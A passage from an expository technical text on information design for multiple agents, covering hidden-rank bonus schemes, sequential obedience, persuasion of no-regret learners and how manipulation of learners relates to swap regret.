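An agent that hears 1 works regardless of what its partner does. An agent that hears 2 is equally likely to have a partner that heard 1 or one that heard 3. It therefore has at least a half chance that its partner will work, so an offer of 3.33 is enough. An agent that hears 3 can then be sure that a partner that heard 2 will work, and the same reasoning continues up to $m+1$. With $m = 1$ this is Winter's scheme. With $m = 10$ the expected total is 6.75, and it approaches 6.67 as $m$ grows, because the offer of 5 becomes rarer.

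This scheme combines payment and information. If the principal could pay only 2.5 per agent, no way of hiding ranks would make shirking unattractive, because an agent unsure of its rank would expect only 0.75 from working.

Each agent's offer must also stay secret from the other agents. Halac and colleagues show that if agents can prove to each other what the principal offered them, the principal can no longer count on paying less than with public bonuses. They suggest this may be why many firms forbid employees to discuss their pay. Sharing a transcript among AI agents would have the same effect, and the cost would return to 7.5.

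A principal that can hide an agent's own bonus from it can reduce the expected total bonus further. Suppose each agent has an independent 1% chance of being told that its bonus is 5. Otherwise it isn't told its bonus, which is 250 if its partner got that message and 0 if not. An agent with the 5 works whatever its partner does. Any other agent can earn a bonus only if its partner has the 5 and is therefore working, so it bases its decision on that case. The expected total is 5.05, close to the total of 5 at which working is only one of several equilibria. Halac and colleagues doubt that such contracts are realistic, since employees normally know the terms of their own pay.

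| Scheme | Bonuses for success | Expected total if both work | Can both shirk in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just enough for obedience | 2.5 each | 5 | Yes |
| Known ranks | 5 and 2.5 | 7.5 | No |
| Hidden ranks | Almost always 3.33 each | About 6.67 | No |
| Agents unsure of their own bonus | Occasionally 250 | About 5.05 | No |

Hiding ranks stops being useful when the agents differ too much. Under the condition Halac and colleagues derive, the principal in this example should hide the ranks as long as one agent's cost of working is less than four times the other's. Beyond that, it should openly rank the lower-cost agent first. Hiding ranks also doesn't help when agents' efforts substitute for each other, as when one good backup makes a second unnecessary. An agent's work is then worth least when everyone else works, so the principal must pay each agent enough to work in that case,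 and gains nothing by reassuring agents that the others will work.

A later paper, *Addressing Strategic Uncertainty with Incentives and Information* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2022), adds a state that the agents do not know. It shows that the principal can split its problem into two steps. The principal first chooses how likely each ranking is in each state, then decides separately for each agent how much that agent learns about the ranking and the state.

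### Informing only one agent

A principal can sometimes remove the worse equilibrium without changing the payoffs. *Asymmetric information allocation to avoid coordination failure* (Moriya and Yamashita, 2015) gives an example with two identical agents and two equally likely states. Each agent gets 5 if both work. If only one works, it gets 1 and its partner gets 2. If both shirk, each gets 0 in the good state and 3 in the bad state.

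If neither agent knows the state, both can shirk in equilibrium, since each expects 1.5 from shirking together and only 1 from working alone. If both know the state, they can still both shirk whenever it is bad. But suppose the principal informs only agent 2. In the good state, agent 2 works whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 doesn't know the state but knows agent 2 works at least half the time. Even if agent 2 shirks in the bad state, agent 1 expects (5 + 1)/2 = 3 from working and (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 from shirking, so it works. Agent 2 can infer this, so it works in the bad state too. The only equilibrium left is for both to work in both states.

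The method also lowers the cost of bonuses. Suppose the success probabilities in the earlier example, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, are averages over two equally likely states. In one state effort matters more, and the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. In the other they are 0.6, 0.7 and 1. If the principal tells only one agent the state, Moriya and Yamashita's formulas give a bonus of 3.33 for each agent, or 6.67 in total, the same as when ranks are hidden. If it tells both, the total rises to 13.33, because it must motivate both agents even when they know that their effort matters little.

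The same problem can make it a mistake to inform even one agent. The bonus must be large enough for the informed agent to work even when it knows the state is bad. If effort matters much less in that state, the extra bonus required can outweigh the benefit of reassuring the agent's partner.

### Sequential obedience

*Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) studies the general question of what a principal can achieve by choosing what agents learn, if it expects them to settle on the equilibrium that is worst for it. In the model, each agent either cooperates or doesn't, and cooperation by others never makes an agent less willing to cooperate. The worst equilibrium is then the one with the fewest cooperators.

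Morris and colleagues replace the obedience constraint for cooperating with a stronger one, called sequential obedience. Imagine that the principal invites agents to cooperate one at a time, in an order that may be random and may depend on the state. Each agent must gain on average by accepting, even if it expects only those invited before it to accept. Write $\gamma$ for an ordered list of invited agents, $\varphi(\gamma \mid s)$ for the probability of that list in state $s$, and $G_i(\gamma, s)$ for agent $i$'s gain from cooperating when only the agents ahead of it on the list cooperate. The condition for every agent $i$ that the principal ever invites is

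$$\sum_{s} \mu_0(s) \sum_{\gamma \ni i} \varphi(\gamma \mid s)\, G_i(\gamma, s) \;>\; 0$$

The ordinary constraint has the same form, except that it counts everyone on the list as cooperating and allows the sum to be zero. The order is used only in the calculation, and in the model the agents all act at the same time. Agents without an invitation must still prefer not to cooperate.

*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (Farhadi and Chli, 2026) shows the difference with three agents. Cooperating costs an agent $c = 2$ and gives it a basic benefit of $b = 1$, plus a complementarity of 1.5 times the share of the other agents who cooperate. An agent gains 0.5 by cooperating if both others do, so a recommendation that everyone cooperate satisfies ordinary obedience. But if the principal invites the agents in a known order, the first cannot count on the others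 to cooperate, so it expects to lose 1 and refuses.

Hiding the order doesn't help in this case, because the average gain over the three positions is still negative. It does help if the complementarity is 2.5 instead of 1.5:

| Complementarity | Gain if first | Gain if second | Gain if third | Average over positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

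When the complementarity is 2.5, an agent that knows it is first still refuses, but an agent that is equally likely to be in any position expects to gain 0.25 if those ahead of it accept. This expected gain is positive when the complementarity exceeds 2. With two identical agents, the equivalent condition is that cooperating is better when the partner cooperates with probability 1/2, which game theorists call risk dominance.

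### Why there must be a state in which cooperating is always best

The agent that expects to gain 0.25 needs a reason to think that those ahead of it will accept. If everyone is certain that $b = 1$ and $c = 2$, there is no such reason. An agent that cooperates alone loses 1, so it remains an equilibrium for everyone to refuse, whatever the principal says. Hiding positions works only if there is some state, however rare, in which cooperating is best whatever the others do. (With unequal agents, it can be enough that this holds for one of them, if the others are then willing to follow in turn.)

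Suppose there is a 1% chance of a favourable state with $b = 3$, in which even a lone cooperator gains 1. The complementarity is 2.5 in both states. In a rough version of Morris and colleagues' method, the principal responds to the favourable state by sending all three agents the number 1 or all three the number 2. In the normal state, it puts the agents in a random order, draws a whole number from 0 to 999, and tells each agent that number plus the agent's position in the order.

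An agent that hears 1 or 2 is at least 88% sure that the state is favourable, so it cooperates whatever it expects the others to do. An agent that hears 3 knows that the state is normal. It is equally likely to be first, second or third, and any agents ahead of it heard 1 or 2 and will cooperate. It therefore expects to gain at least 0.25 and cooperates too. The same reasoning applies to every higher number, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to cooperate in both states. In Halac and colleagues' scheme, the rare bonus of 5 takes the place of the favourable state.

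The principal needs more distinct numbers as the favourable state becomes rarer. Morris and colleagues show that if all refusing is a strict equilibrium in every other state, then under any fixed limit on the number of messages, cooperation disappears as the favourable state becomes rarer. The argument also requires an agent that hears the number 500 to rely on a chain of about 500 inferences about the others. Whether trained agents reach the same equilibrium depends on how they learn, not on whether they can follow that chain.

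The critical agent and the backup do not need a rare state, because the critical agent always gains by working. When each agent gets an extra 0.05 if both work, the ordinary constraint is $0.4 - 0.6q + 0.1q \ge 0$, so the principal can tell the backup to work with probability up to 0.8. The 0.05 counts twice because an agent told to work can earn it in either role. Under sequential obedience with a random order, each agent can count on an invited partner only half the time, which halves the last term. The constraint becomes $0.4 - 0.6q + 0.05q \ge 0$, so $q$ can be at most about 0.73. The principal can therefore guarantee an average of almost 1.73 workers, compared with 1.8 if the agents settle on the better equilibrium. This guarantee requires numbered messages, because if the principal just says "work" at this $q$, both agents resting is still an equilibrium.

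### A rule for choosing when to invite everyone

The full problem is again a linear program, but it has an unknown for every ordered list of agents in every state. For ten agents, there are about 9.9 million lists. Farhadi and Chli give a much faster rule for identical agents, which is optimal if the principal's benefit from partial cooperation is at most proportional to the number of cooperators:

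1. For each state, add up the gains of the first agent to cooperate, the second, and so on, as in the table above.
2. Divide this total by what full cooperation is worth to the principal in that state, and rank the states by the result.
3. Starting from the highest-ranked state, invite everyone in each state until the totals, weighted by the probabilities of the states, add up to zero. In the state where this happens, invite everyone with just the probability that makes the sum zero. In all lower-ranked states, invite no one.

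The states in which cooperation is easy to sustain make up for those in which it isn't, much as the strong students make up for the weak ones in the recommendation letters. In each state, the rule invites either everyone or no one, because each cooperator makes it easier to persuade the others.

Farhadi and Chli apply the rule to three agents deciding whether to get vaccinated, at a cost of 2. Two states are equally likely. In the high-benefit state, $b = 2.4$ and the complementarity is 0.5, so the gains total 1.95. In the low-benefit state, $b = 1$ and the complementarity is 0.1, so the gains total −2.85. The principal should therefore always invite everyone in the high-benefit state, and invite everyone with probability 1.95/2.85 = 0.684 in the low-benefit state. Full vaccination is worth 12 to the principal in the high-benefit state and 6 in the low-benefit state.

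| Disclosure rule | Chance of inviting everyone in the low-benefit state | Principal's payoff in the best equilibrium | Principal's payoff in the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal under ordinary obedience | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Threshold rule, announced publicly | 0.684 | 8.05 | 0 |
| Threshold rule, with private numbered messages | 0.684 | 8.05 | 8.05 |
| Best public rule for the worst equilibrium | 0.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

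The payoffs of 8.05 and 7.2 in the last column are limits that the principal can approach as closely as it likes. A designer who checks only ordinary obedience would choose the rule in the first row and expect 9, but would get nothing if the agents played safe.

Farhadi and Chli attribute the threshold rule's success to private invitations sent in random order, but random order alone can't be enough. The rule invites either everyone or no one, so an invited agent knows that the others are invited too, which is all it would learn from a public announcement. Eliminating the equilibrium in which everyone refuses requires something like Morris and colleagues' numbered messages.

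In a larger example, ten agents decide whether to adopt a technology, with 100 possible levels of readiness from 0.01 to 1. When adoption costs 2, the design based on ordinary obedience recommends it at every level above 0.28, but in the worst equilibrium nobody adopts. The threshold rule recommends adoption only above 0.56, and 24% of the time at exactly 0.56. The theory guarantees the result only if an agent that adopts alone at the highest level of readiness has a positive gain. Here that gain is exactly 0, so the guarantee would hold only at a cost slightly below 2.

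Morris and colleagues prove that inviting everyone or no one is also optimal when the agents differ moderately. In their example, investing costs one firm 7 and the other 8. Each earns 3 more if the other also invests and 9 more if the state is good, which happens half the time. The principal can get 1.9 firms to invest on average if the firms settle on the best equilibrium, but only 1.5 if they settle on the worst.

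All these guarantees assume that private messages stay private. Morris and colleagues prove that if the principal must also plan for the most harmful possible leaks between agents, it can do no better than with a public message. In the vaccination example, it should then replace the numbered messages with the public rule in the last row of the table, which lowers its guaranteed payoff from 8.05 to 7.2.

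## Does one agent that learns from experience come to follow recommendations?

Suppose a single agent learns by trial and error, without knowing the prior or the disclosure rule. Its payoff does not depend on what other agents do, as in the original example of the critical agent and the backup. Whether it comes to follow recommendations depends on the obedience margin and on how close it gets to the best it could have done in hindsight.

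### Three kinds of regret

Regret is the payoff a learner missed by not playing in some simpler way. The table shows eight rounds for one agent when the principal tells the backup to work half the time ($q = 1/2$). As before, working gives the critical agent a payoff of 0.4 and the backup −0.6, and resting gives 0. The last three columns show what the agent would have earned by playing differently.

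| Round | Message | Role | Action | Payoff | Always rest | Follow each message | Swap actions after "work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | work | critical | work | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | work | backup | work | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | rest | backup | rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | work | critical | rest | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | work | critical | work | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | work | backup | work | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
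| 7 | rest | backup | rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | work | critical | rest | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

External regret compares the learner's payoff with the payoff from playing the best single action throughout. Here that action is resting, which would have earned 0 instead of −0.4, so the external regret is 0.4.

Contextual regret is how much more the agent would have earned by taking the best fixed action for each message. Here, following the messages is best and would have earned 0.4, so the contextual regret is 0.8.

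Swap regret compares what the agent earned with the most it could have earned by consistently replacing each action with another. If the agent receives messages, the replacement can depend on the message. This agent would have done best to rest whenever it worked after the message "work", and to work whenever it rested after that message. It would then have earned 0.8, so its swap regret is 1.2.

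A learner has "no regret" of a given kind if its average regret of that kind per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the principal does. An agent can have no external regret and still ignore its recommendations. For example, an agent that rested in all eight rounds would have had zero external regret but a contextual regret of 0.4.

### From regret to obedience

Suppose the principal uses the same disclosure rule in every round. The probability that an agent told to work is critical is then the same each time, so the agent faces the same choice whenever it hears "work". The same is true of "rest", so the agent can learn what to do after each message separately. *Persuading a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) does this by running one copy of an ordinary learning algorithm for each message. With $k$ actions, $M$ messages and $T$ rounds, the average contextual regret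 is at most of order $\sqrt{kM/T}$. The agent needs to observe only its own payoffs.

Extra messages slow learning because the agent hears each one less often. The three-agent example used about 1,000 numbered messages to remove the worse equilibrium. For an agent that learns separately for each message, that many messages make the regret bound about 22 times as large as it would be with two.

Let $f(m)$ be the share of rounds with message $m$, $d(m)$ the share of those rounds in which the agent disobeys, and $\Delta(m)$ the obedience margin. Each act of disobedience costs the agent at least $\Delta(m)$ on average. Contextual regret counts these losses, since following every recommendation is one of the alternatives it considers. If $R$ is the total contextual regret and $\Delta_{\min}$ the smallest margin, then

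$$\Delta_{\min} \sum_m f(m)\,d(m) \;\le\; \sum_m f(m)\,d(m)\,\Delta(m) \;\le\; \frac{R}{T}$$

The share of disobedient rounds is therefore at most the average contextual regret divided by the smallest margin. Lin and Chen use a version of this inequality in their proofs.

At $q = 1/2$, the margin is 1/15 on "work" and 0.6 on "rest". An agent with an average regret of 0.01 can therefore disobey in at most 0.01 × 15 = 15% of rounds. It is told "work" in three quarters of rounds, so it could ignore that message up to one time in five if it always obeys "rest". Under full disclosure the smallest margin is 0.4, so an agent with the same regret can disobey in at most 2.5% of rounds.

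At the principal's optimum, $q = 2/3$, the margin on "work" is zero, so the inequality does not limit disobedience. An agent that never works has no contextual regret, because obeying would also have earned it 0 on average.

With a positive margin, a learner with no contextual regret eventually obeys in almost every round. If its average regret falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, halving the margin means the agent needs four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. These are worst-case figures, and many algorithms learn faster when the rule stays fixed.

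### How hard a policy gradient pulls

In the employer example, the average push on a policy gradient learner was proportional to the obedience margin. The push also depends on how often the agent hears the message and on how likely it already is to obey. Suppose that after "work" the agent works with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, a logistic function of a single parameter $\theta$ that training adjusts. If the margin is $\Delta$, working has an advantage of $\Delta(1-p)$ over the policy's average, and resting has an advantage of $-\Delta p$. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for working and $-p$ for resting. Multiplying, averaging over the two actions and weighting by the frequency $f$ of the message gives the average push on $\theta$ per round:

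$$f\,\Delta\,p(1-p)$$

In this example $f\Delta = (0.4 - 0.6q)/2$, which is the left-hand side of the obedience constraint for "work". A rational agent cares only whether this number is negative, but its size determines how fast a policy gradient agent learns to obey.

| $q$ | Margin on "work" | $f\Delta$ | Updates to go from 50% to 95% obedience | Trials of working needed to see the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
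| 0 (full disclosure) | 0.4 | 0.2 | about 120 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.067 | 0.05 | about 500 | 200 |
| 0.65 | 0.006 | 0.005 | about 5,000 | 26,000 |
| 2/3 (optimum) | 0 | 0 | no average push | no benefit |

The fourth column assumes a learning rate of 1 and exact average gradients. Real training estimates gradients from samples. To show how noisy these estimates are, the last column gives the number of times the agent must work after hearing "work" before its expected payoff is two standard errors above zero. Raising $q$ from 1/2 to 0.65 gains the principal 0.15 workers on average but makes learning ten times slower, even with exact gradients.

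Learning is also slow when the agent nearly always does the same thing, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. An agent that initially works after 1% of "work" messages needs more than five times as many updates to reach 95% as one that starts at 50%.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can adjust its response to each message separately. At $q = 1/2$, the push towards working is 0.05 after "work" and −0.15 after "rest", before multiplying by $p(1-p)$. A network that does not yet distinguish the messages responds to the sum, −0.1, and drifts towards always resting. It then has to learn to tell the messages apart while rarely choosing to work.

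### Repetition in place of commitment

Lin and Chen do not assume that the principal can commit to a rule. In each round, the agent's algorithm first fixes how it will respond to each message, based only on past rounds. The principal then chooses a disclosure rule for that round, which the agent never sees. The principal may know the agent's algorithm and can change its rule between rounds.

In a single round without commitment, the professor writing recommendation letters could not persuade a rational employer at all. A learning employer responds to what happened after earlier letters, so the professor's record can replace commitment. Lin and Chen prove a lower bound on the payoff the principal can get from a learner with no contextual regret, and an upper bound when the learner also has no swap regret.

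The principal can secure its payoff from the classic optimum, less a term of order $\sqrt{R/T}$, using one fixed rule and knowing only a bound on the agent's regret. Under a fixed rule, the agent's average regret equals the amount by which its average behaviour falls short of a best response. The principal therefore chooses a rule with a margin $\Delta$. The margin lowers its payoff by an amount proportional to $\Delta$, and the agent's remaining disobedience can lower it by up to a multiple of $(R/T)/\Delta$. The total loss is smallest when $\Delta$ is of order $\sqrt{R/T}$, and is then of the same order. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) had earlier also shown that a principal facing a learner can do almost as well as in the classic model.

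If the employer's average regret is 0.01, Lin and Chen's formulas imply that the professor should recommend about 38% of the weak students, instead of half. The employer may then reject a recommended student in up to 7% of rounds, but the professor is still guaranteed at least 0.51 per student, compared with 0.67 at the classic optimum. Lin and Chen's general bound, which covers all persuasion problems that meet some mild conditions, is much looser. In the letters example, it allows a loss of 1.06, which is more than the most the professor could earn.

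In the other direction, if the agent has no contextual swap regret, the principal can beat the classic optimum by at most a term of order average swap regret. This holds even if the principal knows the agent's algorithm and changes its own rule from round to round. To see why, take all the rounds in which the agent heard message $m$ and took action $a$, and treat the pair $(m, a)$ as a single message. Over the whole history, these pairs form a valid disclosure rule, because the states still occur with their prior probabilities. Low swap regret means that $a$ was close to the best action in those rounds, so this rule almost satisfies the obedience constraints, and no rule that satisfies them fully can earn more than the optimum.

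In the letter example, a swap regret of 0.01 per round limits the professor's payoff to 0.677, so the agent's mistakes can lower that payoff much more than they can raise it. Lin and Chen, citing *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), note that this upper limit fails if the agent has private information, so it does not cover agents with hints about their own roles.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) replaces commitment with a statistical test. An expert forecasts the probability of each state, and the decision-maker, who has no prior, later observes the true states. The forecasts pass the test if they are calibrated, which means, for example, that rain falls on about 60% of the days for which the expert forecast a 60% chance. The decision-maker acts on the forecasts as long as they pass. If they fail, the expert incurs a penalty until they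 pass again.

The expert can pass without reporting everything it knows. In one of their examples, the true chance of rain is always 80% or 20%. Forecasts of 60% and 40% can pass if the expert mixes the two kinds of day in the right proportions, but forecasts of 100% and 0% fail. Likewise, the professor could state a 50% chance for each recommended student and 0% for the rest. These forecasts are calibrated if the professor recommends half of the weak students.

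Jain and Perchet prove that, with a large enough penalty, an informed expert's best long-run payoff equals what it would get in the persuasion model with commitment. A decision-maker who acts on calibrated forecasts also has no contextual regret. The calibration test requires the agent to find out the true states afterwards, whereas Lin and Chen's learner needs only its own payoffs. Jain and Perchet also list other ways repetition can replace commitment, including private costs of lying, coarse summaries of past behaviour, reputation, and quotas on messages.

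These learners look only at the past, but an agent that plans ahead might disobey now to change what the principal does later. In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) study an agent that may misreport its private information for this reason while the principal is still learning. Their principal uses a delay that makes the agent act almost as if it cared only about the current round.

### Exploiting a learner by changing the rule

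Many common algorithms have no external or contextual regret but can have swap regret. Some of these are "mean-based", which means that after receiving a message, they almost never take an action whose total payoff over past rounds with that message is well below another action's. Lin and Chen show that a principal can do significantly better than the classic optimum against such learners by letting them learn one rule and then reversing it.

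Their example has two equally likely states and three actions. The version here uses simple numbers.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's payoff in state A | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Agent's payoff in state B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Principal's payoff in state A | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Principal's payoff in state B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The classic optimum is 0. The principal gains from R only if B is more likely than A, but a rational agent then prefers M. (Lin and Chen's own table has −2 for the principal when the agent plays M in state A, but their calculation counts 0. With −2, the principal's gains and losses would cancel.)

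Now suppose that after hearing a message, the agent always takes the action with the highest total so far for that message. The game lasts 400 rounds. In the first 200, the principal sends message 1 in state A and message 2 in state B. In the last 200, it swaps the two messages. Each message comes up about 100 times in each half.

| Stage | Message | State | Agent's action | Totals for L, M and R at the end of the stage | Principal's gain |
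|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | A | L | 10, −100, 0 | 0 |
| First half | 2 | B | M | −100, 100, 0 | 0 |
| Second half, first 10 times | 1 | B | L | 0, −90, 0 | 0 |
| Second half, next 90 times | 1 | B | R | −90, 0, 0 | 180 |
| Second half | 2 | A | M | −90, 0, 0 | 0 |

After the reversal, message 1 always means state B, in which M would give the agent 1. But M has a deficit of 100 from the first half, which it doesn't make up until the last round. L loses its small lead after ten rounds, so the agent switches to R. The principal earns 180 over 400 rounds, or 0.45 per round. As the agent's payoff from L in state A shrinks from 0.1 towards zero, the principal's average per round approaches 1/2.

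The agent earns 0 in total and has no contextual regret, because the best fixed action for each message would also have earned 0. Its swap regret is 90, because it would have earned 90 more by playing M instead each time it played R after message 1.

Lin and Chen's example resembles one in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019), where a leader chooses actions instead of messages. The leader earns an average of 1 per round against a mean-based learner, but could earn at most 0 by committing to a fixed strategy.

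Jain and Perchet found independently that an expert can always get the classic persuasion payoff from a mean-based learner, and sometimes more. In their example, the chance of state 1 is either 20% or 80%, and the expert sends "low" or "high". It uses the words honestly for half the game and then swaps them. At first the learner keeps responding to "low" as before, and the expert still earns 2 per round. Once state 1 has followed "low" more than a quarter of the time, the learner switches to an action that would be right if that frequency were the true chance. The true chance is now 80%, and the expert earns 3.2 per round. The switch comes after 1/11 of the second half, so the expert averages 34/11 in that half and 28/11, or about 2.55, overall, compared with the classic optimum of 2. A decision-maker using the calibration test would have limited the expert to 2, because the cumulative frequency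 of state 1 after "low" drifts from 20% towards 50%.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points out that in some games both sides gain when the learner uses an algorithm that is open to manipulation.

Exploiting a learner that has no contextual regret requires at least three actions. With only work and rest, replacing "work" with "rest" whenever the agent worked is the same as always resting. The learner's swap regret after each message is therefore at most twice its regret after that message. If that regret is low, Lin and Chen's upper limit applies. However often the principal reverses its messages, it cannot get more than about 5/3 agents in the role example to work for long.

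### Exploiting gradient learners

The policy gradient learner with two actions is itself mean-based, if its steps are small and we leave out sampling noise. If it starts at $p = 1/2$ with learning rate $\eta$, its parameter after any history solves

$$2\theta + e^{\theta} - e^{-\theta} = \eta\,G$$

where $G$ is the total by which working would have beaten resting in all the rounds with that message. The policy therefore depends only on the running totals, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of $G$. Since the agent has just two actions, the principal cannot exploit it in the long run.

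Another gradient method, projected gradient ascent, updates a probability for each action after every round. It shifts the probabilities towards the actions that would have had higher payoffs, with step size $\eta$, and then moves to the nearest set of valid probabilities. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, note that it has no external regret but is not mean-based, so Lin and Chen's exploitation theorem does not cover it. The same is true of Hedge, which weights actions exponentially by their past payoffs, if its step size shrinks over time.

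Projected gradient ascent is not mean-based because a probability cannot fall below zero. Once an action's probability reaches zero, the algorithm keeps no record of how much further the action falls behind. In the 400-round example, a gradient learner that has settled on L after message 1 moves straight to M when the principal reverses the messages. In state B, M has a payoff of 1 and R has a payoff of 0, so M gains all the probability that L loses. The learner never returns to R, and the principal gains nothing from the reversal after message 1.

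Ahunbay and Bichler also show that projected gradient ascent with suitably shrinking steps has no regret for certain replacements beyond those that external regret covers. One of these replaces every action in a chosen set with a random action from outside it. With two actions, this is the same as swapping one for the other, so here too an agent that can only work or rest has no regret for swaps. With three or more actions, their result doesn't cover some swaps.

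A principal can exploit these gaps by switching repeatedly. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) describes a three-action game in which the learner takes about $2/\eta$ rounds to move from one action to another, and its opponent earns an average of 1/2 per round during the move. The paper uses this game to illustrate the known result that gradient learners can have swap regret proportional to the number of rounds, which lets an opponent beat the best fixed strategy by a similar amount. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (2024) treats steering a gradient learner as a control problem. When the principal's reward depends only on what the learner does, its method aims to earn at least as much as the best fixed strategy.

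The same approach works in persuasion. In the three-action example, let the principal's payoff from R be +1 in state A and −10 in state B. The classic optimum is still 0, because a rational agent plays R only when the chance of B is at least 1/11, which makes the principal's average payoff from R at most 0. The principal uses one message for A and the other for B, and swaps their meanings each time the agent has heard each message $10/\eta$ times.

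When a message changes from A to B, a learner that sees the payoff every action would have given moves straight from L to M. When the message changes from B to A, the learner leaves M for a mixture of L and R. It drops R slowly, because R's payoff is only 0.1 lower than L's. It therefore plays R almost only in state A, where the principal gains. The principal earns about 0.11 per round on average. A smaller step size does not reduce this, provided the game lasts long enough for many swaps.

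A designer who wants a guarantee against such a principal can give the agent an algorithm with no swap regret. This protects only a single learner. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that a principal can jointly manipulate two learners even when each has no swap regret. A second learner can also hurt the principal. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which the principal earns less against two no-regret learners than it could guarantee itself against one.

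## What do gradient methods guarantee when several agents learn at once?

With one agent and a fixed disclosure rule, the average benefit of obeying "work" is the same in every round. When agents affect each other's payoffs, that benefit depends on what the others are doing, so it changes as they learn.

Take the critical agent and the backup again, with an extra 0.05 for each when both work, and suppose the principal tells the backup to work with probability $q = 0.7$. Ordinary obedience allows up to 0.8. If an agent's partner always obeys "rest" and obeys "work" with probability $p$, then the agent's average gain from obeying "work", multiplied by how often it hears that message, is

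$$\tfrac12(0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.7p) + \tfrac12 \times 0.7\,(0.05p - 0.6) = 0.035p - 0.01$$

A policy gradient pushes the agent towards working in proportion to this quantity, which is positive only if $p$ is above 2/7. With exact gradients, two agents that both start out obeying "work" half the time learn to always obey it, while two that start at 20% learn to rest, even though the disclosure rule and the payoffs are the same.

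Regret guarantees hold even when the other agents change their behavior, because regret compares an agent's payoff with what it would have earned against the actions the others took. But these guarantees don't determine which outcome the agents reach. If both agents always rest, neither has regret of any kind, since working alone after a "work" recommendation would have lowered its payoff by about 0.012 each time.

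### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose several agents play the same game many times, and let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of rounds in which they played the combination of actions $a$. Researchers call $\sigma$ the empirical distribution, or average play. It records which actions occurred together, so it can show correlation between the agents' actions even if they never communicate.

Average play is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent would have gained by playing one fixed action $a_i'$ throughout:

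$$\sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,\bigl[u_i(a) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\bigr] \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } a_i'$$

It is a correlated equilibrium if no agent would have gained by replacing any action $a_i$ it played with another:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\bigr] \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } a_i, a_i'$$

The sum in the coarse condition is the negative of the agent's average external regret against $a_i'$. So if every agent's average external regret vanishes, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Similarly, vanishing swap regret leads to correlated equilibria.

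The condition for correlated equilibrium has the same form as the obedience constraint, with the agent's own action in place of a recommendation. The condition for coarse correlated equilibrium instead sums over all the agent's actions, so gains from good actions can offset losses from bad ones. Fujii calls the coarse version unnatural when a mediator gives recommendations, because it assumes that an agent must follow a recommendation even when it would do better to deviate.

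A game from Ahunbay and Bichler shows the difference. Retold as a task, agent 1 works at a left or a right site and always gets 0. Agent 2 goes left, goes right or stays idle, and gets 1 if it works at the same site as agent 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose their average play is:

| | Agent 2 left | Agent 2 idle | Agent 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 right | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

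Agent 1's payoff never changes, so all its constraints hold with equality. The constraints for agent 2 are:

| Constraint | Payoff from the distribution | Payoff from each alternative | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.8 | always left 0.5, always idle 0, always right 0.5 | Yes |
| Obey "left" | 1 | idle 0, right 0 | Yes |
| Obey "right" | 1 | idle 0, left 0 | Yes |
| Obey "idle" | 0 | left 0.5, right 0.5 | No |

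Choosing a site by coin toss would always be better than staying idle, yet play can pass the coarse test with idleness in up to half of all rounds. If a principal drew recommendations from this table, a rational agent 2 would ignore a recommendation to stay idle.

With only two actions, the two conditions coincide, because always resting is the same deviation as replacing "work" with "rest".

### Private information

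*No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) extends the coarse result to agents with private information. It treats each agent as a set of separate learners, one for each piece of information the agent might hold, and only one of them plays in a given round. If each learner has no external regret, average play almost surely converges to a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent, whatever it knows, would gain by switching to a fixed action. If the private information is a message from the principal, the condition that each learner has no external regret amounts to the agent having no contextual regret.

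Hartline and colleagues assume that the agents' information is independent. Messages about roles generally aren't independent, since an agent told to rest can infer that its partner is critical. Fujii allows correlated information, and we can also handle it by having $\sigma$ count states as well as actions. If chance draws the state afresh each round and every agent's swap regret vanishes, average play approaches a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

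Learning does not give agents information they lack. Each agent's action can depend only on its own information and on what happened in earlier rounds, so independent learners cannot arrange for agent 1 to work exactly when agent 2 gets new information in that round. A mediator that collects the agents' information could arrange this.

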